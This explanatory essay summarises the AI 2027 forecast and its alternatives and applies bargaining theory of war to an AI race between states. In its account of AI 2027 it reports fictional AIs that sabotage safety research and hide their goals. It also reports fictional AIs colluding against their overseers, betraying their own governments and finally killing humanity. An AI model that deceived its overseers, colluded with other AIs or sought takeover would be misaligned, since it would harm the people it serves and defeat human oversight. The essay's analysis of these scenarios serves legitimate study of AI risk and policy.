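# Alternatives to the AI 2027 scenario: slower takeoff, many AI powers, and the risk of war

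## What did AI 2027 predict about a US–China race, war and a deal?

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a forecast about artificial intelligence written as a story. It follows a fictional American company and its Chinese rival, roughly month by month, as they race to build superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The story splits into two endings in October 2027. In the "race" ending, AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, humanity survives, with a small American committee in charge of the most powerful AI. In both endings, the United States and China arm against each other but sign a treaty and do not go to war.

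The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, and in 2021 had written an earlier forecast that anticipated American export controls on AI chips. He wrote AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI safety advocacy group; and Romeo Dean, who studies the production and use of AI chips. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text to make it lively.

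The AI 2027 team worked forwards from the present, writing one period, asking what would happen next, and continuing until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, many times. They also drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which a group plays out the arrival of advanced AI over a few hours. The scenario has two endings, and the team recommends neither. They wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they started from the same fork and looked for the course most likely to leave humans in control, so it is weaker evidence of what they expected.

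The year in the title was the team's most likely single year for the arrival of human-level AI. Their median, the date by which they gave even odds, was somewhat later. Lifland's median for AI that outdoes the best human programmers was 2030, and the team has revised its forecasts since. The AI Futures Project's reply to early readers, *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, explains part of the gap between the most likely year and the median. Suppose a stock market crash, a war over Taiwan and mass public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening, and each would slow AI down. A story that takes the likelier branch every time leaves out all three. Yet if the three are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

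### Timelines, takeoff and the balance of power

Timelines are forecasts of when a given level of AI will arrive. Takeoff is the period from AI that automates coding or AI research to superintelligence, and people call it fast if it takes months and slow if it takes years. In AI 2027's race ending, takeoff takes nine months. A superhuman coder, which can do all the coding work of an AI company's best engineers faster and more cheaply, arrives in March 2027. By August there is a superhuman AI researcher, which does the same for all the thinking involved in AI research. Superintelligence follows in December.

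AI 2027 arrived at nine months by estimating how long each step would take if humans did all the work, then dividing by how much AI would speed the work up. For the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, it guessed that humans alone would need 3.5 years, or 42 months. It assumed the speed-up would grow exponentially from 5 times at the start of the step to 25 times at the end. If x runs from 0 to 1 across the step, the speed-up is 5 · 5ˣ, and the time needed is the integral of 42 / (5 · 5ˣ), or about 4.2 months. Both inputs are guesses, and AI 2027 attached large uncertainty to them.

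Timelines and takeoff speed are separate forecasts, and one can change without the other. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the progress they assign to 2027 could plausibly run up to five times faster or slower, so with the same starting date it could take ten weeks or five years. The superhuman coder might also not appear until 2035, and superintelligence could still follow within months. But Kokotajlo and colleagues said a later superhuman coder would lengthen their takeoff forecast too, because slow progress before that milestone suggests slow progress after it.

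A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. In a multipolar world, several states, firms or AI systems have comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. *AI 2027* describes a two-sided contest in which each side fears that the other will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Russia hints at "strategic countermeasures", Europe's AI is too weak to matter, and most other countries watch.

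### From coding agents to a leaked memo

AI 2027 calls the leading company OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and places its competitors three to nine months behind. OpenBrain builds AI that speeds up AI research and uses each model to help make the next. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50% faster. That summer China's General Secretary begins to bring the country's best researchers together around one firm, DeepCent, and sets up a fortified data-centre zone at the Tianwan nuclear plant. China holds about 12% of the world's compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI) and is about six months behind. Some in the Party already talk of blockading or invading Taiwan, whose factories make America's AI chips.

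In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. The thieves use an insider's credentials to copy the file, which is about 2.5 terabytes, in 25 pieces from 25 servers in under two hours. The President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation, but they do no serious immediate damage because the Chinese zone has cut its outside connections. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan.

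Agent-3, the superhuman coder, arrives a month later. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. Even so, algorithmic progress becomes only four times faster, because other parts of research hold it back.

By August 2027 both governments are drawing up plans for force:

- In Washington, the White House tightens chip export controls and prepares to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the President direct private industry, to hand other American companies' data centres to OpenBrain. As a final option it asks the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centres physically. Diplomats sketch an arms control treaty, but officials prefer to widen the American lead.
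- In Beijing, doves suggest stealing the weights again, perhaps by infiltrating a data centre in person. Hawks urge action against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC still supplies more than 80% of American AI chips. Chinese diplomats also propose arms control and get nowhere.

At this point DeepCent is two months behind, with 10% of the world's compute against OpenBrain's 20%.

OpenBrain's next model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human, but it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. The evidence for this is indirect. Copies of Agent-4 do better on some safety research tasks when testers add random noise to them, which suggests that the model had been sabotaging its own work. Probes of its internal activity also repeatedly flag deception and AI takeover. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*, foreign leaders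 demand a pause, and the White House forms an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders.

Researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause would lose a two-month lead over China unless the government sabotages the Chinese project, probably with physical strikes, or negotiates a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme and unlikely. The committee votes 6–4, siding with the researchers in one ending and with their opponents in the other.

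### The race ending

The committee keeps Agent-4 running. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of OpenBrain's, and hides this. In November 2027, China's General Secretary offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. He understands that AI could soon let the United States bring down his government, and his experts have made him fear misalignment. Most Americans favour talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees with them.

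The military build-up follows in 2028, and the AIs promote it. Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is developing new drones, hypersonic missiles and an AI-assisted nuclear first strike, and offers weapons to match. The Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. AI 2027 lists among the weapons a fleet of undersea drones that would track enemy nuclear submarines, ready to destroy them all at once so that the enemy could not retaliate after a nuclear attack. Meanwhile, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, have secretly agreed to support each other against the humans.

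In 2029 the two countries sign a treaty to end the build-up, use AI peacefully and replace both national AIs with a single successor, Consensus-1, which the two superintelligences propose and design together. Its stated purpose is the flourishing of America, China and everyone else. Each country replaces the chips that ran its old AI, under international monitoring. But both old AIs are misaligned, and Consensus-1 is a real compromise between their goals, with no rival left. It waits until mid-2030, when people have come to trust it, and then kills almost all of them with biological weapons.

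### The slowdown ending

Here the researchers get the six votes. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, catches the copies in contradictory lies and shuts the model down. It then builds Safer-1, a less capable model whose reasoning humans can read in English. The President takes over most of the compute of the five largest trailing American AI companies and sells it to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's compute to 50%.

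By December 2027, OpenBrain has lost its lead because of the slowdown, but it now has five times as much compute as DeepCent. Chinese leaders expect DeepCent to fall behind. They want a mutual slowdown and consider going to war if they cannot get one. They were preparing to invade Taiwan anyway. Diplomats discuss doing nothing, going to war, pausing AI development, merging all research into one international project, or setting up an international regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

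The engineers think each government could verify that the other was keeping an agreement. Inspectors could confirm that chips are off, or tamper-resistant devices could report what each chip is doing. Each side would assume the other had hidden some data centres. AI 2027 considers this tolerable at first, because a secret cluster with 5% of the old compute would do research at roughly 5% of the old speed. In the scenario, the obstacle is political. Neither government wants to look as if it has given in, and neither quite trusts the devices, so they do nothing.

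In February 2028 the President asks OpenBrain's new model, Safer-3, for advice and gets three options. America can hold its AI back and let China overtake it, or it can make a deal. It can also race until it can crush China militarily or destroy it from within, at the risk that China sees this coming and starts a war, possibly a nuclear war. Chinese officials are already making vague threats of war. The President chooses to race. He reasons that China may not fight, and that if it does, the two sides can probably reach a deal before the war goes nuclear. DeepCent's model gives similar advice in Beijing. American cyberattacks, and the precautions they force on China, now slow Chinese AI progress by 40%.

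Superintelligence arrives in April with Safer-4, and the deal follows in July. Without the Chinese leaders' knowledge, DeepCent-2 admits to Safer-4 that it is misaligned and offers to betray China. Under the bargain, Safer-4 would get the rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 would get the rest. For a few extra percent of those resources, DeepCent-2 will also let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government. The two AIs then write a decoy treaty for the public, which appears to give both countries nearly everything they want. Safer-4 reports the whole bargain to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy.

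Consensus-1, which also appears here, is an AI whose first priority is to enforce the treaty, above any later order or retraining. Both countries replace their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1, and they do so at the same pace so that neither gains by backing out partway. In an example from Kokotajlo and colleagues, a country that defects when the replacement is 30% complete would have to fight all of its adversary's infrastructure and the 30% of its own that already upholds the treaty. Hidden data centres matter less as the replacement proceeds, because each country's own machines will track them down. The governments don't need to trust each other under this scheme, but each depends entirely on the honesty of the AI that negotiated for it.

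Chinese leaders learn this in 2030. Pro-democracy protests break out, the Party's own AI sabotages the crackdown, and a bloodless coup aided by drones leads to elections. Countries then join a world government under the United Nations' name, which the United States evidently controls.

### Why there is a deal and no war

In both endings, Chinese leaders seek a slowdown from American leaders and fail to get one, and the eventual treaties are the work of AIs. Fast takeoff explains part of this, since a government that expects its lead to grow every week has little reason to stop. But AI 2027 could have had the President accept the concessions in November 2027, and instead has him refuse.

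The peace in the story does not mean that the AI Futures Project thought war improbable. Its *About Us* page reports results from more than 30 runs of the tabletop exercise. Players always launch cyberattacks, sometimes Taiwan is invaded, and a few games escalate to World War 3. The page gives no exact counts. Every game begins in April 2027 of the story, when a superhuman coder exists and China already has its weights, so the exercises show what players do once they accept the scenario's premises but cannot test those premises.

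Five of those premises matter most for war and for deals.

The first is a takeoff of about a year. In September 2027, OpenBrain makes a year of ordinary algorithmic progress every week. At that pace, a two-month lead amounts to more than eight years of ordinary research, so even a short lead becomes frightening.

The second premise is a single dominant American firm. An early critic, Max Harms, expected a group of racing competitors instead. The AI Futures Project replied that most industries have a technological leader, and that in a fast takeoff even a small lead in time becomes a big gap in capability. That reply depends on the first premise and is much weaker if takeoff is slow.

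The third is a Chinese rival only months behind, which makes every proposal to pause look like surrender to Washington. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained objected that AI 2027 underrates the chance of China matching or passing the United States. The fourth is that model weights can be stolen, which helps keep the rival that close.

The last premise is that AIs can bargain with each other and bind themselves to the result. Nobody can build a treaty AI like Consensus-1 today. AI 2027 argues that building one would be easy once someone has learned to align a superintelligence, because an AI that reliably follows a company's rules could follow a treaty just as reliably. But in the scenario's race ending, nobody has learned to align AI with human wishes, and the treaty AI serves the AIs that built it.

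The authors asked people who disagreed to write their own versions. They announced plans to give thousands of dollars in prizes to the best alternative scenarios, and the AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for any of high quality. The later scenarios change these assumptions:

- *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, by a writer called Yitzi, lengthens the timelines.
- AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors one month behind, and changes how the attempt to shut down Agent-4 goes.
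- CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, varies both the speed of progress and the number of leading developers.
- *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project itself, changes the governments' failure to negotiate a slowdown.
- Writers who regard AI as a normal technology reject the fast takeoff and expect AI to spread through the economy about as slowly as earlier inventions did.

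## Why would the speed of progress and the number of powers affect the risk of war?

In AI 2027's slowdown ending, Chinese leaders consider war because they expect their AI project to fall behind. Whether a slower race, or one with more competitors, would give them less reason to fight depends on why states go to war. Many political scientists treat war as failed bargaining, an approach that draws heavily on two articles by James Fearon and Robert Powell.

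### Why a deal usually exists, and how it fails

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight. War kills people and destroys wealth, so two states that could foresee its likely result would both do better to agree on that result in advance.

In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that leaves each of them more than $30. More generally, suppose state A would win a war with probability p, and the war would do damage worth a share cA of the stake to A and a share cB to its rival B. Both prefer peace if A gets a share between p − cA and p + cB. This interval is called the bargaining range, and it widens as the expected damage grows. The result assumes that leaders do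 not like gambling on war for its own sake and that they can divide the stake.

States can fail to find a deal within the range because each has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to mislead the other. Before the Russo-Japanese war of 1904–05, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's army. Japanese leaders could not correct them, because Russia had no reason to believe a boast and revealing the war plan would have made it less likely to work.

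AI may be harder still to judge from outside. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) debated whether a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across a broad range of tasks, would destabilise relations between states. In her own paper, Sarah Kreps points out that governments can count missiles, whereas AI progress lies in datasets, code and private computing clusters.

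A deal can also fail when both sides have complete information, because a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength (the commitment problem). Its rival may then prefer to fight while it still has good odds.

Fearon allowed that a stake nobody can divide, such as a throne, could also prevent a settlement, but he doubted that this explains many wars. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that indivisible stakes are not a separate explanation for war. Two states could award the throne by lottery, with the same odds that a war would give them but without the destruction of a war. They don't, because nothing would make the loser accept the result. Sole control of a superintelligence also looks like a stake that nobody can share. If Powell is right, the problem is how to enforce whatever arrangement the parties choose.

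### When a declining state attacks

A preventive attack is one by a state that fights now because it expects to be weaker later. Fearon's model shows when the commitment problem leads to such an attack. State A is rising and state B is declining, so A's chance of winning a war increases from p1 now to p2 in every later period. In each period, A demands a share of the stake, and B either accepts or fights. The winner of a war keeps the whole stake from then on. B values a benefit next period at δ times the same benefit today, where δ is between 0 and 1. Fighting reduces B's total payoff by c, where the whole stake is worth 1 per period.

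B compares two payoffs:

- If B fights now, it can expect (1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − c. The division by 1 − δ adds up all the future periods.
- If B waits, A will use its new strength to push B down to what B could get by fighting next period, which is (1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − c. The most A can offer to make up for this is the whole stake in the current period, worth 1. Waiting therefore brings B at most 1 + δ[(1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − c].

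B attacks if fighting now pays more. Multiplying both payoffs by 1 − δ and cancelling gives the condition in Fearon's article:

δ·p2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)²

With δ = 0.9 and c = 2, the right-hand side is 0.02. The table applies the condition to three cases.

| A's chance of winning | δ·p2 − p1 | B's payoff from fighting now | B's best payoff from waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps from 0.5 to 0.95 | 0.355 | 3 | 1 | War |
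| Rises from 0.5 to 0.55 | −0.005 | 3 | 3.25 | Peace |
| Rises from 0.1 to 0.15 | 0.035 | 7 | 6.85 | War |

With the jump, the model's formula has A demand 115% of the stake in the second period, which is impossible. Capping the demand at the whole stake raises B's payoff from waiting from −0.35 to 1. B attacks either way, but the cap matters when the cost of war is very high. B then gives way at any cost above 4, whereas under the uncorrected formula B would still attack at a cost of 35.

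On this view, a takeoff is dangerously fast if power shifts a long way before the two states can renegotiate. Suppose A's chance instead climbs from 0.5 to 0.95 in nine steps of 0.05, with a new round of bargaining after each. The total shift is the same as in the single jump, but the condition for attack fails at every step because A can compensate B along the way. AI 2027's nine months leave very little time for such bargaining.

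A's chance of winning rises just as slowly from 0.1 to 0.15, but B attacks anyway. By waiting, B gives up 0.05 of the stake in every later period, which is worth 0.45 today. In return it can get the whole stake now instead of the share 1 − p1 that it would expect from fighting, a gain of p1. Waiting also delays the loss c by one period, which saves 0.2. These gains come to 0.7 when p1 is 0.5, so B waits. They come to only 0.3 when p1 is 0.1, because B already expects to win nearly everything and A has almost nothing left to offer it. With steps of 0.05, B attacks whenever A's chance starts below 0.25.

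How seriously to take this depends on which state makes the offers. In Fearon's model, state A makes every demand and keeps everything the two states save by avoiding war. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers and keeps the savings. If war destroys a fifth of the stake in this version, the jump from 0.5 to 0.95 still leads to war, but the rise from 0.1 to 0.15 does not. The danger of sudden shifts therefore depends less on who makes the offers than the danger of small ones does.

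Powell also showed that three kinds of commitment problem share one mechanism, a large and sudden shift in power. If war destroys a share d of the stake and both states care enough about the future, peace breaks down when a state's chance of winning shifts by more than d/(1 − d) at once. If war destroys a fifth of the stake, the threshold is 0.25. The shift may come from growth, as in a preventive war; from declining to strike first when striking first gives a large advantage; or from conceding something that itself brings military power, such as the Golan Heights. Conceding compute could also shift power this way, since a state that hands over chips bargains from a weaker position later.

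The attacker doesn't need to expect an invasion in any of these cases. Fearon stressed that a declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. His example is 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russian power and Russia could not credibly promise restraint in the Balkans. Even in that case, he thought the worry made Germany more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

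### What a slower race would change

The clearest benefit of slower progress is time to solve the commitment problem. A deal on AI needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others are keeping it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, notes in his paper for Kreps and colleagues' collection that past arms control agreements took years to negotiate and support with technical research. Slower progress also gives a state that is falling behind time to protect its forces. In the same collection, Fearon considers it plausible that shorter timelines would be more destabilising because they raise the risk of a panicked response.

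A slower shift in power also gives states more time to compensate their rivals. Fearon observed in a 1995 article that a rising state can benefit from giving up some of its new strength if that keeps its rival from attacking. In the European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let others make matching gains. The evenly paced chip replacement in AI 2027's slowdown ending follows a similar principle.

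But rivals can also use the extra time to steal model weights, sabotage data centres, build up their arms or catch up. Catching up may calm the state that was behind but alarm the one that is losing its lead.

A long stand-off is also expensive. Powell describes how a state may attack even without a shift in power, because deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. He quotes President Eisenhower, who feared in 1953 that the cost of permanently deterring the Soviet Union would "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". The United States paid that cost for decades without attacking, so the pressure can be resisted, but it would grow the longer an AI arms race lasted.

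Kreps argues that a quick approach to AGI could be safer than a slow one. In her view, the dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments must guess at each other's capabilities and intentions. Brundage argues that speed itself is dangerous, because companies and countries in a hurry cut corners on safety and security.

They disagree partly because they worry about different causes of war. Kreps worries about private information, which a shorter period of guessing would limit. But a faster rise in one side's power would still make the commitment problem worse. Kreps also assumes that governments can observe test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. This transparency is what reduces the guessing, and states could have it in a slow race too.

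Better information does not always favour peace. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* says that uncertainty about AGI could increase the pressure for preventive action, or could discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they cannot gauge.

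### Two powers or many

AI 2027 has two powers that matter. Political scientists have debated since the 1960s whether such a bipolar world is more stable than a multipolar one.

Kenneth Waltz argued that war is less likely with two great powers than with several, because each knows where the main threat lies and neither depends heavily on allies who might desert it or drag it into their own quarrels. With more powers, leaders have to guess who will side with whom, and they can guess wrong. Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued in 1964 that having more powers makes war less likely. Five powers form ten pairs instead of one, so the same two states may be opponents on one issue and partners on another. Each power must also divide its attention among four others, which leaves less hostility and fewer weapons to direct at any single rival. It is hard to tell from history which view is right,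 because the main modern example of a world with two great powers is the Cold War, and nuclear weapons may explain the lack of a direct war between the superpowers better than the number of powers does.

Fearon argued that multipolarity can cause war between rational states only by creating an information problem or a commitment problem. More AI powers would make the information problem worse, because there would be more hidden projects and less certainty about alliances. The commitment problem might ease. If several states or firms are close to the frontier, any one of them is less likely to gain a crushing lead, and destroying its data centres would leave the others' running. An attacker would therefore gain less from a strike while suffering much the same losses.

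Having more powers seems to cause the most difficulty for agreements between them. If ten states sign a treaty and each independently has a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all ten comply is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With two signatories, it is about 90%. For ten signatories to have a 95% chance of full compliance, each would need about a 99.5% chance of complying.

Independence is a strong assumption, because states watch each other. Companies already do, and Brundage notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said in a policy that it might relax its safeguards if others did. If each of the ten signatories complies 95% of the time, all ten would comply 95% of the time if they always acted alike, but only 50% of the time if no two ever cheated at once. Independence gives 60%, and the correlation between signatories matters as much as their number. Signatories could act alike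 because of common inspections, which could make them all more reliable, or because of a sudden technical breakthrough, which could tempt them all to cheat.

Cheating by one signatory may not ruin a treaty either. A signatory with 1% of the world's compute could break the rules without threatening the rest, but one with 30% probably could not. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think traditional arms control suits AI badly, because civilian and military systems can be functionally identical and inspectors would have to see states' military and economic secrets. They propose a small cartel of leading states and companies that would enforce common standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, to make military AI recognisable.

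### How likely is a preventive attack over AI?

Judgements of the overall risk differ. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It finds a significant risk of war, mainly because of commitment problems.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, are less alarmed. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. One possible reason, based on the bargaining model, is that a monopolist already has most of what it wants and a newcomer can offer it little, as with state B when A's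 chance of winning is only 0.1. Attacking a weak newcomer may also do the monopolist less harm.

The RAND study also appeared as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised it in his newsletter. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, the risk depends on four variables:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
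- how well the various forms of preventive action would work
- what those actions would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

The first three correspond closely to terms in the bargaining model. RAND considers an attack most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Those expectations are close to AI 2027's assumptions. Clark concludes that the risk falls if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because governments that are behind may feel they have time to catch up. He also infers that persuading leaders of AI's power could make an attack more likely.

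Fearon, in his 2025 paper for the RAND collection, doubts that the shift in power would be as large as such leaders fear. A state that can destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's AI. To disarm it, the attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all its nuclear weapons in an operation that nobody can rehearse. The defender could respond by using decoys, isolating its command systems from outside networks, or smuggling small nuclear devices into the attacker's country. Nuclear weapons therefore keep war very destructive, which in his earlier model limits what a rising state can demand. If that is right, it would not be worth risking nuclear war to reach AGI first or to attack the state that does.

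Leaders would have to believe this, however. Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the same collection that stability depends more on what decision-makers expect of AGI than on what it can do. A government that wrongly thinks it is about to lose its nuclear deterrent has the same motive to attack as one that is right. Mueller also gives a reason China might hold back that is missing from the simple model. China might prefer to let American companies reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. In that case, an attack would destroy what it hoped to take.

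### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of preventive action to promote stability. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

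Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a state racing for superintelligence endangers its rivals, because it may be able to dominate them if it keeps control of the AI and puts everyone in danger if it loses control. Rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, which in their view would be relatively easy. Rivals might secretly degrade a training run, launch a cyberattack on a data centre or, at the extreme, bomb it. A state that expects sabotage has little to gain from racing.

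Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI states, but that keeping it stable would take work. They recommend that states spell out in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals partly observe what happens inside them. A related idea, mutually assured compute destruction, would instead protect a deal states have already signed.

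The trigger for action is harder to recognise under MAIM than under nuclear deterrence, which weakens the comparison. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which is usually obvious. Under MAIM, a state must decide that a rival's project has become a bid for dominance before the rival has used it. Mueller expects outsiders to have difficulty tracking progress towards AGI precisely. If takeoff lasts weeks, the rival may finish before anyone acts, but if it lasts years, no single training run stands out as the one to stop, and each side may draw the line in a different place.

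Sabotage might also achieve less than Hendrycks and colleagues suppose. In AI 2027, American cyberattacks slow Chinese progress but do not stop it. A state that can only delay its rival has to attack repeatedly, or more violently, and every attack may start a wider war. The victim may also not know who attacked it. As Mueller notes, a missile strike would be obvious but a cyberattack or an assassination might not be, which weakens any threat to punish it. With several capable powers, the victim would have more suspects and could retaliate against the wrong one. Iran has already attacked data centres physically, bombing Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 during its conflict with the United States.

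Critics have therefore proposed other ways to maintain stability. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to great powers enforcing limits on AI by threatening to attack each other, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also prioritise resilience over winning the race or slowing it down. Clark reports that RAND's study of preventive attack recommends spreading data centres out, fortifying them and building spares, so that an attacker would gain less.

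This advice is hard to combine with MAIM, which deters a bid for dominance only if data centres remain easy to disable. Fortified data centres make a preventive attack less attractive, but they also protect a state that really is racing for dominance. Which risk is greater depends largely on how much power such a state could gain before its rivals could respond.

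## What happens if superintelligence arrives later and takeoff is slower?

In November 2025, seven months after AI 2027 came out, its co-author Romeo Dean published a slower forecast, *A 2032 Takeoff Story*. In it, the superhuman coder arrives at the start of 2033, almost six years later than in AI 2027, and the story then splits into two branches. In one, an American company builds superintelligence within eight months and humans lose control of it. In the other, takeoff lasts almost two and a half years, China builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it, and the United States surrenders.

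The fast branch has a takeoff about as short as AI 2027's nine months but moves it to 2033, so it shows the effect of later timelines alone. The slow branch also makes takeoff slower.

Dean wrote the story over three Sundays. He calls its endings weak and has since changed his mind on some details, but he still thinks it is close to what he most expects. He advises other scenario writers to branch at the 30th and 70th percentiles of their takeoff forecasts, so he probably considers both of his own branches fairly ordinary outcomes.

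### From selling products to automating code

In Dean's story, American AI companies spend the late 2020s competing for users, because an AI agent with 100 times as many users collects 100 times as much feedback for training the next version. The companies build data centres all over the world to serve customers quickly. In 2028 they add more compute abroad than in the United States, and in 2029 there is growing evidence that Chinese spies get into the foreign sites far more often than the American ones.

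The four leading American companies together earn nearly $100 billion a year from AI in early 2026 and $1 trillion in late 2028, which is about 1% of world output. By late 2032, AI revenue passes $10 trillion. Dean calls this the 10% economy, measuring it against world output in 2024. World output has grown to $180 trillion by late 2032, so AI's share is nearer 6%.

Revenue understates how much work AI does, because AI is much cheaper than the people it replaces. In 2032 it performs about half of the tasks that made up the 2024 economy, and American unemployment reaches 10% (Dean's summary gives 7–8%). AI is the main issue in that year's presidential election. President Vance wins with popular measures that restrict some AI companions and make it harder to replace workers, but nobody slows AI development. One of Dean's open questions is whether job losses could lead governments to slow AI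 and perhaps coordinate with China.

AI was already good at coding in 2025, but in Dean's scenario it doesn't automate the job until 2033. He says the delay occurs because companies cannot easily train AI on long, complicated tasks, for which useful feedback is hard to automate and expensive to collect from people. He tracks progress by time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. On a realistic set of coding tasks, the time horizon at 80% reliability is eight hours in early 2030, when AI speeds up research at AI companies by only 40%. The horizon reaches four months by October 2032 and then doubles every month. The superhuman coder arrives when AI can do a year of work with 90% reliability.

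### How China catches up

In the story, Chinese leaders decide in late 2026 that American AI companies are extending their lead, and they triple government spending on the chip industry to $120 billion a year. Lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns onto silicon, is the hardest thing for China to replace, and the Dutch company ASML leads the world in it. Dean estimates that China was 15 years behind ASML in 2023. Chinese firms take apart ASML machines, hire foreign engineers on very high salaries and benefit from cyberattacks on ASML. This helps them advance twice as fast as ASML once did, and later four times as fast. By early 2031 they are mass-producing chips with extreme ultraviolet machines, the most advanced kind, and three years later they have caught up completely.

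The table gives the figures behind China's lead in the slow branch. An H100-equivalent is the compute provided by one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| | United States or Western suppliers | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip output in early 2031, adjusted for quality | about twice China's | about half the West's |
| Growth in output from 2031 to early 2034 | 4-fold | 8-fold |
| Price of an H100-equivalent in 2034 | $2,500 | $500 |
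| Cost of making it | $1,000 | $500 |
| Spending on AI chips | 2–3 times China's | — |
| Robots in early 2032 | 40 million | 200 million |
| Cost per robot | $10,000 | $2,000 |

Dean's figures allow anything from a tie to a Chinese lead of 2.5 to 1. If Western output starts at twice China's and grows fourfold while China's grows eightfold, the two are level in early 2034. The figures for spending and prices suggest that China is ahead, because American companies spend two to three times as much as Chinese ones but pay five times as much per chip, which gets them 40–60% as many chips.

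The price gap also depends on a political choice. Chinese companies buy chips at cost, while American companies pay a price that includes $1,500 of supplier profit. If American companies paid only the manufacturing cost, the same budget would buy them 1 to 1.5 times as many chips as China gets, provided the factories could make them. A president as willing to intervene as the one in AI 2027's slowdown ending might also cap chip prices.

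China's lead in robots is clearer. Both countries have spent about $400 billion on them by 2032, but China gets five times as many for the money. Robots then help build chip factories and work in them, which turns China's manufacturing lead into a lead in compute. China also has five times as many AI researchers, or about twice as much research talent after Dean adjusts for quality.

After talking to experts, Dean has since lowered his estimate of the chance that China's lithography progresses this fast from 50% to about 30%. That makes the slow branch's reversal considerably less likely. However, he now expects China to have 4 to 10 times as many robots as the United States, which mostly strengthens China's position. In the story, robots train in realistic simulated video, but he now thinks companies are more likely to use other kinds of simulation, pay people to do physical tasks while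 wearing cameras, or fill warehouses with practising robots.

A commenter on *A 2032 Takeoff Story* questioned whether electricity would also give China an advantage, since a $20,000 chip that draws one kilowatt would need about $500 of solar panels and $3,600 of batteries, which anyone can buy. Another reader replied that America's difficulty is getting permission to build, not the cost. At the prices in Dean's story, where an H100-equivalent costs $2,500 in 2034, the panels and batteries would cost more than the chip. Cheap energy could then matter a good deal, unless newer chips do the same work with much less power, as they probably would.

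### The fast branch: superintelligence in eight months

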